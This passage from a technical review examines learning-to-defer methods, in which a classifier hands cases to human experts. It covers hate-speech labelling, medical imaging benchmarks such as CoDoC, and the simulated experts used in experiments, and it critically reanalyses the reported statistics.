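The systems scored 2 to 5 points higher than the better of the expert and the classifier alone, but almost none of this gain came from team training. The scores for $L_{CE}$ differ from those for confidence comparison by +0.14, +0.49 and −0.18 points, and Mozannar and Sontag describe the methods as comparable. They didn't test selective prediction, which should do well with the first expert because that expert is equally reliable on every tweet.

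The oracle combines a separately trained classifier with a deferral rule that uses the expert's true accuracy for each dialect. It scored highest with all three experts, although its classifier was trained without any information about the expert. On this dataset, better information about the expert improved the score more than adapting the classifier to the expert did.

Systems with similar accuracy can treat the two dialects differently. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system flags harmless tweets as hateful or offensive when they are in AAE. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the expert who was equally accurate on both dialects. Combining the two widened the gap to 45 points with confidence comparison and 29 with $L_{CE}$. This may be because the classifier was wrongly confident about many harmless AAE tweets and classified them itself,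 while it deferred the harmless non-AAE tweets it was unsure about. The human could then correct mistakes mainly on non-AAE tweets.

### A recorded vote as the expert

Mozannar and colleagues replaced the simulated expert with a random recorded vote in their 2023 benchmark. The two experiments share the tweets, the targets and two of the methods, but much else changed:

| | 2020 experiment | 2023 benchmark |
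|---|---|---|
| Human | simulated, 75% accurate on AAE and 90% on other tweets | one of the votes behind the target |
| Input to the classifier | a vector for each word | a vector for the whole tweet, from a pretrained language model |
| Network | convolutional | feedforward |
| Training / validation / test split | 60 / 10 / 30 | 70 / 10 / 20 |
| $L_{CE}$ | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| Confidence comparison | 92.4% | 92.1% |
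| Selective prediction | not tested | 92.6% |
| $L_{RS}$ | not tested | 92.4% |

$L_{CE}$ went from half a point ahead of confidence comparison to 0.8 points behind it. The network and its input changed at the same time as the expert, and either could have altered the ranking, so the better result may not be due to the simulated expert. Even in 2020, $L_{CE}$ led by half a point with only one of the three simulated experts.

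Within each dialect, the simulated expert makes mistakes at random, so it is as accurate on ambiguous tweets as on obvious ones, but the recorded voter is least accurate on the tweets that divided the coders. A classifier that does poorly on ambiguous tweets should therefore gain more from deferring to the simulated expert, even if both experts have the same overall accuracy.

In the 2023 benchmark, team training with $L_{RS}$ scored 92.4%, 0.2 points below selective prediction at 92.6%. That difference is about 10 tweets in a test set of nearly 5,000, so the two are best treated as tied. The 1.3-point gap between selective prediction and $L_{CE}$ is about 64 tweets, which is harder to explain by chance.

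Mozannar and colleagues also ran three other team-training methods on these tweets. The one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick scored 91.9%, the mixture-of-experts loss 90.7%, and the differentiable triage of Okati and colleagues 90.6%. Differentiable triage again had to use single votes, but vote shares would have helped less here than on Galaxy Zoo, because a unanimous vote of three gives the human a loss of zero. With vote shares and no limit on deferral, the method would assign about two thirds of the training tweets to the human, however good the classifier was.

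### Deferring to several crowd workers

Three anonymous votes per tweet give little information about any particular moderator. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, collected new labels and kept each worker's answers separate. They selected 1,471 of the tweets, balanced across the three classes and the two predicted dialects, and 170 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled them. Each tweet received about ten labels. The target was the original label, with hate speech and offensive language merged into one class. None of the new votes counts towards the target, so the 2/3 floor no longer applies.

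The workers' accuracy varied widely, from 38% to 98%, with a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 13 points. If each worker labelled between 50 and 100 tweets, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 to 6 points, so most of the variation is not due to chance.

There is much less evidence that workers specialise by dialect. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on non-AAE tweets, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE tweets, by an average of 7.1. Keswani and colleagues compare these differences to the dialect biases of their simulated experts. But a worker who labelled 25 to 50 tweets from each dialect and was equally accurate on both, at 77%, would show a difference of roughly 7 to 9 points by chance. A system that sends AAE tweets to the workers who scored well on them could therefore be choosing workers mostly by chance.

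The system that Keswani and colleagues trained doesn't choose between one person and the classifier. It gives everyone a weight for each tweet, including the classifier, and adds up the weights of those who answered "offensive". If the total is more than 0.5, the system also answers "offensive". The training loss is

$$L=\alpha_1 L_{\text{clf}}-\alpha_2\big[y\log\hat y+(1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\big],$$

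where $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the classifier's own loss, $\hat y$ the system's probability for "offensive", and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance. The classifier's answer is part of $\hat y$, so it learns partly from the team's errors.

The first test of this system used the full dataset and 20 simulated experts, 15 of them less accurate on AAE tweets and five less accurate on other tweets. The classifier alone scored 89% and the joint system 92%. A version that minimises the loss for the worse-off dialect group reached 98%. An older crowdsourcing method, which treats a separately trained classifier as one more worker and picks the most reliable workers, scored 96%. Compared with that method, joint training therefore lowered the score by 4 points in the first version and raised it by 2 points in the second.

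With the real workers, the classifier alone scored 78% and the joint system 85%. The comparison does not include a separately trained deferral system, so the 7-point improvement mostly reflects the value of asking people. A simple majority vote of all the workers who labelled a tweet was right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than the joint system. When Keswani and colleagues limited the number of people consulted, the system needed a committee of around 60 to match or beat the classifier, which is more people than a platform could realistically ask about one tweet. They attribute the need for such a large committee to having too few labels from each worker to tell the workers apart.

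### Errors and opinions

The benchmark counts it as a human error when a volunteer calls a spiral galaxy smooth, and also when a coder calls a tweet hate speech and two others call it offensive. The volunteer has probably missed something in the image. The coder may have misread the tweet, or may have understood it and disagreed about where hate speech begins.

Some of the votes are plainly mistakes. Davidson and colleagues describe a tweet that objected to a sports team's racist name but was labelled as hate speech. They suggest that the coders skimmed it and reacted to the slur. The majority was wrong, so a coder who read the tweet properly would lose a point for disagreeing.

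Other disagreements are about what counts as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues found that coders tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist language as only offensive. The study's written definition includes language intended to insult members of a group. A coder who applied it to women as well would often be outvoted, and the benchmark would then count that coder's label as a mistake even though it followed from a careful reading of the definition.

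The workers Keswani and colleagues recruited also seem to have disagreed with the original labels systematically, not just through random slips. If ten people are each right 77% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 96% of the time. The actual figure was 87%, which means many workers disagreed with the original labels on the same tweets. The instructions may explain some of this, because workers chose among five descriptions, such as threats against a group or profanity, instead of the original three classes.

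Random clicking also doesn't easily explain the least accurate worker's score of 38%. Choosing at random among the five options would give about 60%, because four of them count as offensive and so do two thirds of the tweets. Never marking a tweet as offensive would give about 33%. This worker may have had a very high bar for offence or may have clicked the last option almost every time, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

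If coders disagree partly because their opinions differ, the target label depends on who happened to vote. Suppose 60% of possible coders would call a tweet hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. The majority vote of three random coders would be "hate speech" 65% of the time and "offensive" 35% of the time. The same answer could be right with one panel and wrong with another, and a better classifier wouldn't solve this.

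System accuracy on these tweets is therefore the rate at which a system agrees with the majority of a small crowd. This is a fair basis for comparing deferral methods, since every method faces the same targets, but it is weaker evidence that deferring improves moderation. Palomba and colleagues use hate-speech moderation as an example of a system whose developers can compare the classifier's answer with the human's on every deferred post. The developers would still need a target to tell which answer was right. A platform could get one from experienced moderators applying its written policy, and a departure from that policy would then count as an error even if the moderator sincerely disagreed with the policy. The crowd votes are a looser standard because the coders had a definition but no shared practice in applying it.

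## Medical images read by clinicians

Medical benchmarks can compare a reader's answers with a more reliable reference than the majority vote of a small crowd, such as a diagnosis that several doctors agreed on after discussion, or the result of a later biopsy. This is possible because a patient either has a collapsed lung or doesn't, while whether a tweet is hateful is partly a matter of opinion. The readers are also trained clinicians, doing a task for which researchers often propose learning to defer.

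Clinicians' time is expensive, so few images have several readings. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, has over 224,000 images with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports, but its public validation set, labelled by three radiologists, covers only 200 patients. Mozannar and Sontag used CheXpert with a simulated radiologist. Many diseases are also rare, so even a large dataset may contain few patients whose disease a reader could miss.

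Mozannar and colleagues and Wilder and colleagues use recorded medical readings to test team training, in which the classifier is trained to work with the human. Raghu and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and only add a deferral rule, as do Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Experiments with a fixed classifier can measure the benefit of deferral, but not the added benefit of team training.

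| Experiment | Cases | Human's answer | Target | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | about 4,000 chest X-rays | one radiologist's reading | radiologists' consensus | trained for the team |
| Wilder and colleagues | 127 lymph node slides | one pathologist, under time pressure | one expert with unlimited time | trained for the team |
| Raghu and colleagues | retinal photographs | one or more doctors' grades | grade agreed after discussion | fixed |
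| Dvijotham and colleagues, breast cancer | 25,856 women in the UK test set | first reader, or two readers with arbitration | biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months | fixed |
| Dvijotham and colleagues, tuberculosis | 23,954 people | radiologist's reading | laboratory test | fixed |
| Sun and colleagues | 324 chest X-rays | pooled answer of several radiologists | the dataset's reference labels | fixed |

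### Chest X-rays with a consensus target

The X-rays in the 2023 benchmark come from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Majkowska and colleagues (2020) supplied radiologists' readings for about 4,000 of them. The benchmark treats four findings as separate yes-or-no tasks, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and airspace opacity (a pale area where something other than air fills part of the lung).

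Majkowska and colleagues describe their reference standard as adjudicated by radiologists, which usually means that doctors discuss an image until they settle on an answer. Unlike a majority vote, discussion can correct a mistake that most readers made, because one reader can point out a faint line that the others overlooked.

As with the hate-speech tweets, the human's answer is one of the recorded readings, picked at random. If that reading also influenced the consensus, the benchmark overstates the human's accuracy.

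The classifier is a DenseNet121 that had already trained on X-rays without these human readings. The test sets have about 800 images, so one image changes system accuracy by about 0.12 points. Averaged over five random splits, system accuracy was:

| Method | Airspace opacity | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{RS}$ | 91.3% | 97.6% |
| $L_{CE}$ | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| One-vs-all | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| Mixture of experts | 89.4% | 97.8% |
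| Differentiable triage | 89.4% | 97.8% |
| Selective prediction | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| Confidence comparison | 90.5% | 97.8% |

On airspace opacity, team training with $L_{RS}$ scored 0.8 points above confidence comparison, the better baseline. This gain is larger than its gain on CIFAR-10H, the hate-speech tweets or any noise level of ImageNet-16H, but it is only about six images in 800. If two equally good systems differed on 40 test images, the difference in their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points by chance on a single split, and somewhat less averaged over five. $L_{CE}$ and one-vs-all also scored slightly above both baselines, which makes a small real gain more plausible.

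On pneumothorax, $L_{RS}$ scored 0.2 points below confidence comparison, a difference of one or two images. Four quite different methods all scored 97.8%, which would be unlikely unless they made nearly the same decisions. They may all have deferred almost every X-ray to the radiologist, or all have answered "no pneumothorax" almost every time.

On the other two findings, no method beat the human alone. The $L_{RS}$ system always deferred to the human, so its classifier contributed nothing and saved the radiologist no time.

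### Why accuracy is a weak measure for rare findings

Accuracy can't distinguish a system that always asks a good radiologist from one that never reports a pneumothorax, if the two happen to make the same number of errors. Suppose 24 of 800 patients have the condition. A system that always answers "no" is 97% accurate and misses all of them. Two other systems could each make 18 errors and so have the same accuracy of 97.75%:

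| | Missed patients | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 15 of 24 | 3 | 97.75% |
| System B | 3 of 24 | 15 | 97.75% |

Most doctors would prefer System B, because a false alarm usually leads to another test while a missed pneumothorax may go untreated. Medical studies therefore report *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that the system detects, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it that the system clears. System A has a sensitivity of 37.5%, and System B has 87.5%.

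The training losses in the 2023 benchmark also count a missed disease and a false alarm as equal errors, so they train the classifier and the rejector for high accuracy rather than for finding the few patients who are ill. A method that finds more of the ill patients but raises more false alarms could rank last in the benchmark's results.

### Lymph node slides read under time pressure

Wilder and colleagues took their medical data from CAMELYON16, a competition to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Each case is a microscope image of a whole section of lymph node tissue. An expert pathologist with unlimited time supplied the target label. A panel of pathologists diagnosed 127 of the slides under realistic time pressure, and the human's answer is one of their diagnoses, chosen at random.

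This arrangement is cleaner than a consensus target because the panel's answers don't set the target. The difference in conditions also makes the human's errors easier to interpret, since many are probably mistakes the same person would have avoided with more time.

The 127 slides are far too few to train an image network from scratch, so Wilder and colleagues pretrained their models on another 270 slides, which had no panel diagnoses. An image network estimates the chance of cancer in small patches of a slide, and these estimates form a heat map. The researchers then summarise the map in a few features, such as the size of the largest suspicious region. The comparison between joint and fixed training covers only the small networks that use these features.

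For the decision-theoretic methods described in the Galaxy Zoo section, joint training reduced total loss by these amounts, averaged over query costs, with the range in brackets:

| Network | All errors count equally | A missed cancer counts double |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4.5% (−3.1% to 10.4%) | 5.1% (−1.3% to 15.2%) |
| Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% (0.3% to 2.7%) | 1.9% (−0.8% to 4.9%) |
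| Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% (0% to 2.3%) | 1.7% (−0.7% to 2.3%) |

The discriminative methods, which directly learn the classifier and the decision to ask, gained more from joint training. It reduced their loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers and 20 hidden units, but made no difference with 50 hidden units. When a missed cancer counted double, joint training also reduced the loss of the 50-unit network, by up to 10%.

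These gains are small in terms of patients. If the total loss is 0.15, a 2% reduction is 0.003, or less than half a slide out of 127. Wilder and colleagues found statistically significant differences for the discriminative methods. For the decision-theoretic methods, some comparisons were not significant, and the largest differences in two of the three settings they plotted reached only $p<0.15$.

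As on Galaxy Zoo, the largest gains came from the weakest networks. Using a larger network instead is a less convincing alternative here, because with so few slides it may fit the training data too closely. Wilder and colleagues argue that limited data often makes a simple model the sensible choice.

The best evidence that joint training adapted to the pathologists is the change in where the model made errors. Using two features of the heat map, Wilder and colleagues identified a region with 10% of the slides and over 68% of the human errors. The fixed model was wrong on 29% of the cases in this region, and the jointly trained model on none. The joint model made more errors than the fixed model in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Team training is supposed to produce this division of labour. However, a tenth of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement probably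 involves only about four slides, and the researchers identified the region by looking at the errors.

### Individual radiologists and pathologists

Individual strengths could matter more among specialists than among crowd workers. *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, by Hemmer and colleagues, includes readings from several radiologists. It belongs with the team-training experiments because its classifier is trained together with the system that assigns the cases.

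Learning what one person is good at takes many labels from that person, especially when the findings are rare. If 3% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a radiologist who has read 1,000 of them has seen only 30 cases. If the radiologist detected 80% of those cases, the standard error of that sensitivity is about 7 percentage points, so two radiologists with the same skill could easily appear 10 points apart. The other 970 X-rays give a precise estimate of how often each radiologist raises a false alarm, but they don't show who is better at finding the disease.

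Tissue image datasets have more balanced tasks and complete sets of labels. Nguyen and colleagues used Chaoyang and MiceBone labels from real annotators.

In Chaoyang, one annotator agrees with the target 99% of the time, so always asking that person gives 99% system accuracy without a classifier. This leaves little room to improve accuracy by choosing between people, and a deferral system is useful mainly because it can save the best annotator's time. This annotator may be exceptionally skilled, or may have had a large influence on the target.

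### Retinal photographs graded by several doctors

Raghu and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. Doctors grade a photograph of the back of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or higher needs to see a specialist. The researchers evaluated their method on photographs that each have many individual grades and one adjudicated grade, which doctors gave after discussing the image. The target is the adjudicated grade.

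Two small networks estimate whether the doctors or the algorithm are likely to make a mistake. One is trained to predict whether doctors will disagree with each other about a photograph, and the other whether the algorithm's reading will differ from theirs. Both use disagreement as a substitute for error, so an image that all the doctors misread in the same way can be mistaken for an easy case.

The system then ranks the photographs by the difference between the two estimates. The algorithm grades the share where its advantage is greatest, and doctors grade the rest. If there are 1,000 photographs and doctors have time to give 1,000 grades, automating half of the photographs lets each remaining one receive two grades instead of one. Part of the reported improvement comes from these extra grades.

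The algorithm was better than the doctors on average, but the doctors had a lower chance of error on about 5% of the photographs. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40%. Ranking the photographs by the algorithm's own uncertainty gave better results than either the doctors or the algorithm alone, and using the two error-predicting networks improved the results further. The researchers could identify 35% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors using uncertainty alone, and 44% using the two networks.

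In the retinal experiment, a model of human error improved on a plain uncertainty ranking, whereas on ImageNet-16H, confidence comparison did worse than selective prediction. But the retinal networks also include a new estimate of the algorithm's error, so the improvement may not come entirely from modelling the doctors.

Raghu and colleagues also tested an ideal ranking based on the true difference in error, which did much better than the predicted one. They take this to mean that better prediction of errors could bring large gains. But the ideal ranking is too high a goal, because it uses the adjudicated grade to find the algorithm's mistakes. A rejector that sees only the photograph could never identify all of them, because it would have to know the diagnosis already.

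### CoDoC: a deferral rule for a locked classifier

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they can't retrain, because of regulation or because the manufacturer owns the model. Dvijotham and colleagues designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) for this situation. Its rejector receives only the score $z$ that the existing classifier gives an image, and uses it to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or ask a clinician.

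The rule needs three recorded facts about each past patient: the classifier's score, the clinician's answer $m$ and the target $y$, where 1 means disease and 0 means none. The classifier reports disease when $z$ is at least some threshold $\theta$. A weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. If the aim is to maximise $\lambda$ times sensitivity plus $1-\lambda$ times specificity, the advantage of deferring at score $z$ is

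$$A(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,f(z,m{=}1\mid y{=}1)-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,m{=}1\mid y{=}0) & \text{if } z<\theta,\\[4pt](1-\lambda)\,f(z,m{=}0\mid y{=}0)-\lambda\,f(z,m{=}0\mid y{=}1) & \text{if } z\geq\theta,\end{cases}$$

where $f(z,m\mid y)$ measures how common that score and that clinician's answer are among patients with target $y$. The system defers when $A(z)$ is positive. In the first line, the classifier would report no disease, so asking a clinician helps if it catches enough missed patients to outweigh the extra false alarms. In the second line, the classifier would report disease, and the clinician may correct a false alarm or wrongly dismiss a real case.

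With few patients, the estimates of $f$ are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them over neighbouring scores. This helped on a small set of US mammograms. On the large UK mammography and tuberculosis datasets, CoDoC's results were nearly identical to those of a plain search for the best thresholds, which is a form of selective prediction.

#### Breast cancer screening

In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may arbitrate. Dvijotham and colleagues tested deferral to the first reader alone and to the whole double-reading process, and tuned each version for either sensitivity or specificity:

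| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

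Of the 25,856 women in the test set, 414 had a confirmed cancer. A program that always answered "no cancer" would miss all 414 but still have the highest accuracy, at 98.4%, compared with about 95.6% for double reading and 96.4% for the CoDoC system in the last row.

The last row is the strongest result because it improves on double reading in both columns. It corresponds to about three more cancers found and 200 fewer false positives, and deferral reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint's abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in its results table imply about 20%.

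The other versions involve a trade-off. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the version that needs only 0.15 readings per woman as more accurate than double reading. It would cause about 100 fewer false alarms but miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test allows this 3-point loss of sensitivity because it treats a result as "non-inferior" if it is worse by less than 5 points. For a screening programme, that loss could matter more than a small gain in specificity.

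The system also worked with readers whose answers it hadn't been trained on. In the UK test, it improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. The rejector uses only the classifier's score, so it can't adapt to what a particular reader finds difficult, but it also doesn't need many readings from that person.

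A target based on biopsies depends partly on the reader, because most women who have a biopsy have one because somebody saw something suspicious. At one US hospital, a cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days of the mammogram, so a cancer that the reader missed would often be missing from the records. The readers' sensitivity there was 96.7%, compared with 62.7% for the first reader in the UK, where the records covered 39 months and so included the next screening round. Other differences between the two populations may explain some of this gap, but the shorter follow-up probably makes the US readers look better than they were, just as including a person's own vote in the target would.

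That US test set also included only about 30 cancers among its 7,074 examinations, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means 29 of 30 were detected. CoDoC matched the readers' sensitivity and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The evidence that sensitivity stayed the same is weaker than the evidence for the specificity gain, because it comes from very few patients rather than thousands of examinations.

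Recorded readings can also reflect information that the classifier did not have. At another US screening centre, readers could consult a three-dimensional breast scan as well as the ordinary mammogram. CoDoC with a single reader found 56.9% of the cancers there, compared with 50.0% for readers alone and 48.3% for the classifier alone. Such readings are useful for testing deferral, because a reader's extra information is a good reason to defer.

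#### Tuberculosis screening

The tuberculosis data come from three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays, and five commercial classifiers scored them. The target is the result of a laboratory test that everyone in the dataset had, so a radiologist's opinion could not influence who was tested.

Deferral improved three of the five classifiers, raising specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 points with no significant loss of sensitivity. The system deferred to a radiologist for roughly one person in three or four. Deferral did not clearly improve the other two classifiers, which were already much better than the radiologists.

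Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could have helped those two by letting the system train on the test data and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the classifiers. The result rules out a large gain from any rule that uses only the score, but a rejector that sees the X-ray could still do better, because two X-rays with the same score can differ greatly in how hard they are for a radiologist to read.

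A later system for liver CT scans follows a similar plan. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Its decision model reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. This reduction doesn't show whether training the classifier for the team of model and radiologist would have improved the diagnosis.

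All the CoDoC results come from replaying past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical in its announcement.

### Radiologists with and without AI guidance

Collab-CXR is a newer dataset of 324 chest X-rays read by up to ten radiologists, both with and without help from an AI model. Sun and colleagues call their experiment on it the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but the lymph node and NIH experiments had already used such readings.

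Different combinations of radiologists read different images, so there weren't enough readings to train a separate rejector for each person. Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' probabilities into one answer for each image and finding. Pooling can cancel out individual mistakes, so the pooled accuracy of 91.9% may be higher than that of a typical radiologist in the study. A hospital that defers to one person wouldn't get this benefit.

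The AI model alone was 92.0% accurate over 14 findings. Ordinary deferral between the model and the pooled radiologists also reached 92.0%, so it did not improve accuracy. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector overfitted because the dataset is small.

They then added a third option, asking the radiologists and showing them the AI's output. The guided radiologists alone were 92.3% accurate, but the system with all three options reached 97.5%. This jump is hard to explain because the rejector scored 97.5% even when its only input was the name of the finding. With only that input, it had to make the same choice for every image when judging a given finding, so its accuracy could be no higher than the best option's accuracy on each finding, averaged over all 14. Three options that are each about 92% accurate could produce such an average only if they did well on very different findings.

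Other details in the paper make that unlikely. Sun and colleagues designed their simulations to resemble Collab-CXR, and in all but 7–14% of cases they set the guided radiologist's performance between that of the AI and the unguided radiologist. An option between two others is never the best choice, so adding it should help only occasionally. The result needs an independent check before it counts as evidence for guided deferral.

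Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays. The unguided radiologists' readings were real, but the researchers simulated the AI model by flipping correct answers at random, with a different error rate for each finding. Ordinary deferral, which had gained nothing on Collab-CXR, beat the better of the human and the AI by 4.0 points on CheXpert and 1.3 on VinDr-CXR. The larger datasets may have helped the rejector. But the simulated AI was also as likely to fail on an obvious image as on a difficult one, so its mistakes probably coincided with the radiologists' mistakes less often than a real classifier's would.

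## How simulated experts are built and what gains they show

Sun and colleagues simulated the AI model and used real radiologists, but most deferral researchers train a real classifier and pair it with a *simulated expert*. This is a program that looks up the target for each case and, following a rule the researcher wrote, returns either the target or a wrong answer.

One reason to simulate experts is that people take a long time to label images. The CIFAR-10H workers each labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 60 hours to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and 1,600 hours for the 1.28 million of ImageNet. An experiment with 20 experts would need 20 people to do this, while a program can generate all their labels in seconds.

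Simulation also lets researchers make the expert better at one class and leave everything else unchanged, which isn't possible with people. And they know the expert's true chance of being right on every case, which is one of the two quantities the best deferral rule compares, so they can check whether a system has learned it.

### The recipes

Most recipes divide the cases into regions and set the expert's accuracy in each. For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag choose a number $k$ between 1 and 10. The expert is always right on the first $k$ classes and picks one of the ten classes at random on the rest, so its overall accuracy is $(10+9k)\%$, or 55% for $k=5$. For CIFAR-100, the expert is right 94% of the time on the first $k$ of the 100 classes and guesses on the rest. They based the 94% on the best image classifier of the time, which scored 93.8%, rather than on measurements of people.

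Newer methods simulate several specialists at once. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, use animal specialists for CIFAR-100 and dog specialists for ImageNet. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give each expert its own share of the classes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes a test on news articles in four categories, with three experts who each know two of the categories.

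| Data | Where the expert is strong | Accuracy there | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | first $k$ classes | 100% | 10% (guessing) |
| CIFAR-100 | first $k$ classes | 94% | 1% (guessing) |
| CIFAR-100, animal specialists | 2 classes each | 94% | 75% on the other 48 classes of living things, guessing on the rest |
| ImageNet, dog specialists | 5 breeds each | 88% | 75% on the other 115 breeds, guessing on the rest |
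| Four image datasets, two experts | 30% of the classes each | 100% | 0% |
| News articles | 2 of 4 categories each | 100% | 25% (guessing) |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | patients with support devices | 70% to 100% | 50% or 70% |

The dialect-dependent expert for the hate-speech tweets has the same form, with dialect in place of class.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2023) built *FiFAR*, a dataset of synthetic bank-account applications with answers from 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application instead of on fixed regions, and the analysts differ in bias and in which details affect them. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can review, so a system can't send everything to the best one.

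For photographs of skin lesions, Verma and Nalisnick used a second neural network in place of the dermatologist. Like a person, the network makes mistakes on particular images, whereas an expert built from regions makes them at random within a region. But two networks trained on similar photographs may well make mistakes on the same images, which would make deferral look less useful than it would be with a dermatologist.

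### One expert with a speciality

Mozannar and Sontag tested the CIFAR-10 expert with the same deliberately small WideResNet that they used on CIFAR-10H, and varied $k$. System accuracy for every second value was:

| Classes the expert always gets right | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=1$ | $L_{CE}$, $\alpha=0.5$ | Confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.00% | 91.01% | 90.56% |
| 4 | 92.42% | 92.69% | 91.41% |
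| 6 | 95.06% | 96.03% | 94.15% |
| 8 | 97.30% | 98.25% | 97.35% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

$L_{CE}$ has a reported average lead of 1.01 points over confidence comparison. This roughly matches only the results for $\alpha=0.5$, where the ten scores give an average lead of 0.99 points. With $\alpha=1$, the version of the loss that has the consistency guarantee, the average lead is 0.45 points, and $L_{CE}$ falls slightly behind at $k=8$ and $k=9$.

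A lower $\alpha$ puts less weight on fitting cases that the expert gets right, so the network defers them more readily, even if it could have answered them itself. This suits the simulated expert, who never errs on the first $k$ classes, but it would be riskier with people such as the CIFAR-10H workers, who labeled 91% of cat images correctly.

Given unlimited data, the best rule for a rejector is to send the first $k$ classes to this expert and keep the rest. Mozannar and Sontag trained a rejector to do this, but it scored 1.94 points lower than $L_{CE}$ on average, and lower than confidence comparison at nearly every $k$. The rejector doesn't take the classifier's confidence into account. If it mistakes an image from another class for one of the first $k$, it sends the image to an expert who can only guess, even though the classifier might have labeled it correctly.

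The largest gain on these images came from using less data. With $k=5$ and only 2,000 training images, $L_{CE}$ scored 70.12% and confidence comparison 62.33%. (The paper gives the difference as 7.89 points, but the two scores are 7.79 apart.) The systems used very different amounts of human time, however:

| Training images, $k=5$ | Method | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on the images it kept |
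|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $L_{CE}$ | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| 2,000 | Confidence comparison | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| 50,000 | $L_{CE}$ | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| 50,000 | Confidence comparison | 72.1% | 92.5% |

Trained on 2,000 images, the baseline classified almost three quarters of the test images itself and got 41% of those wrong. It was probably overconfident, as it was on CIFAR-10H, and correcting its probabilities on held-out data might have closed much of the gap without any team training. Mozannar and Sontag instead attribute the gap to the baseline having to fit two networks to the same few images.

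The gain with all 50,000 images is smaller but easier to interpret. The two systems deferred nearly the same share of images, so extra human answers can't explain why $L_{CE}$ was 0.9 points more accurate.

On CIFAR-100, $L_{CE}$ beat the confidence-comparison baseline by an average of 1.60 points of accuracy for $k$ between 30 and 90. Its lead was under 0.2 points at $k=10$ and $k=20$, and the baseline was slightly ahead at $k=100$. This pattern is expected if the gain comes from the expert's speciality, because the expert is useful on only a tenth of the images at $k=10$ and is equally good on all of them at $k=100$. But $L_{CE}$ again deferred more often. At $k=70$, where its lead was largest at 2.4 points, it deferred 38% of the images and the baseline deferred 20%, which is about seven extra human answers for each error avoided.

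### Data made to suit team training

The cases can also be simulated, as when Mozannar and Sontag turned their two-group example into an experiment. Each case is a list of ten numbers drawn from one of four normal distributions, one for each combination of group and class. The expert applies the best possible rule for one group, and the classifier and the rejector are again limited to linear boundaries. The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times, each time with new random distributions, 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

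With $\alpha=0$, $L_{CE}$ beat confidence comparison by an average of 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also matched an oracle that was given each training case's group and trained its classifier only on the group the expert couldn't handle. The difference was 0.22 points (interval −1.71 to 2.15).

With $\alpha=0.5$ or $\alpha=1$, the same loss only matched confidence comparison. The model is too simple to fit both groups well, so any pressure to fit the expert's group pulls the flat boundary away from the other group. The 6.39 points are therefore what team training can gain when the classifier is very limited, the expert's speciality coincides with a group of cases, and training ignores the target wherever the expert is right.

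In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues went further by building data on which a perfect system is guaranteed to exist, and Mao and colleagues extended the method to two experts. Both groups first draw a random linear system that either answers each case or defers it to an expert. If the system answers, they use its answer as the target. If it defers, they pick the target at random and make the chosen expert correct. Because the deferred cases contain no clue to their targets, a classifier can only guess on them, and only deferral can bring the error to zero.

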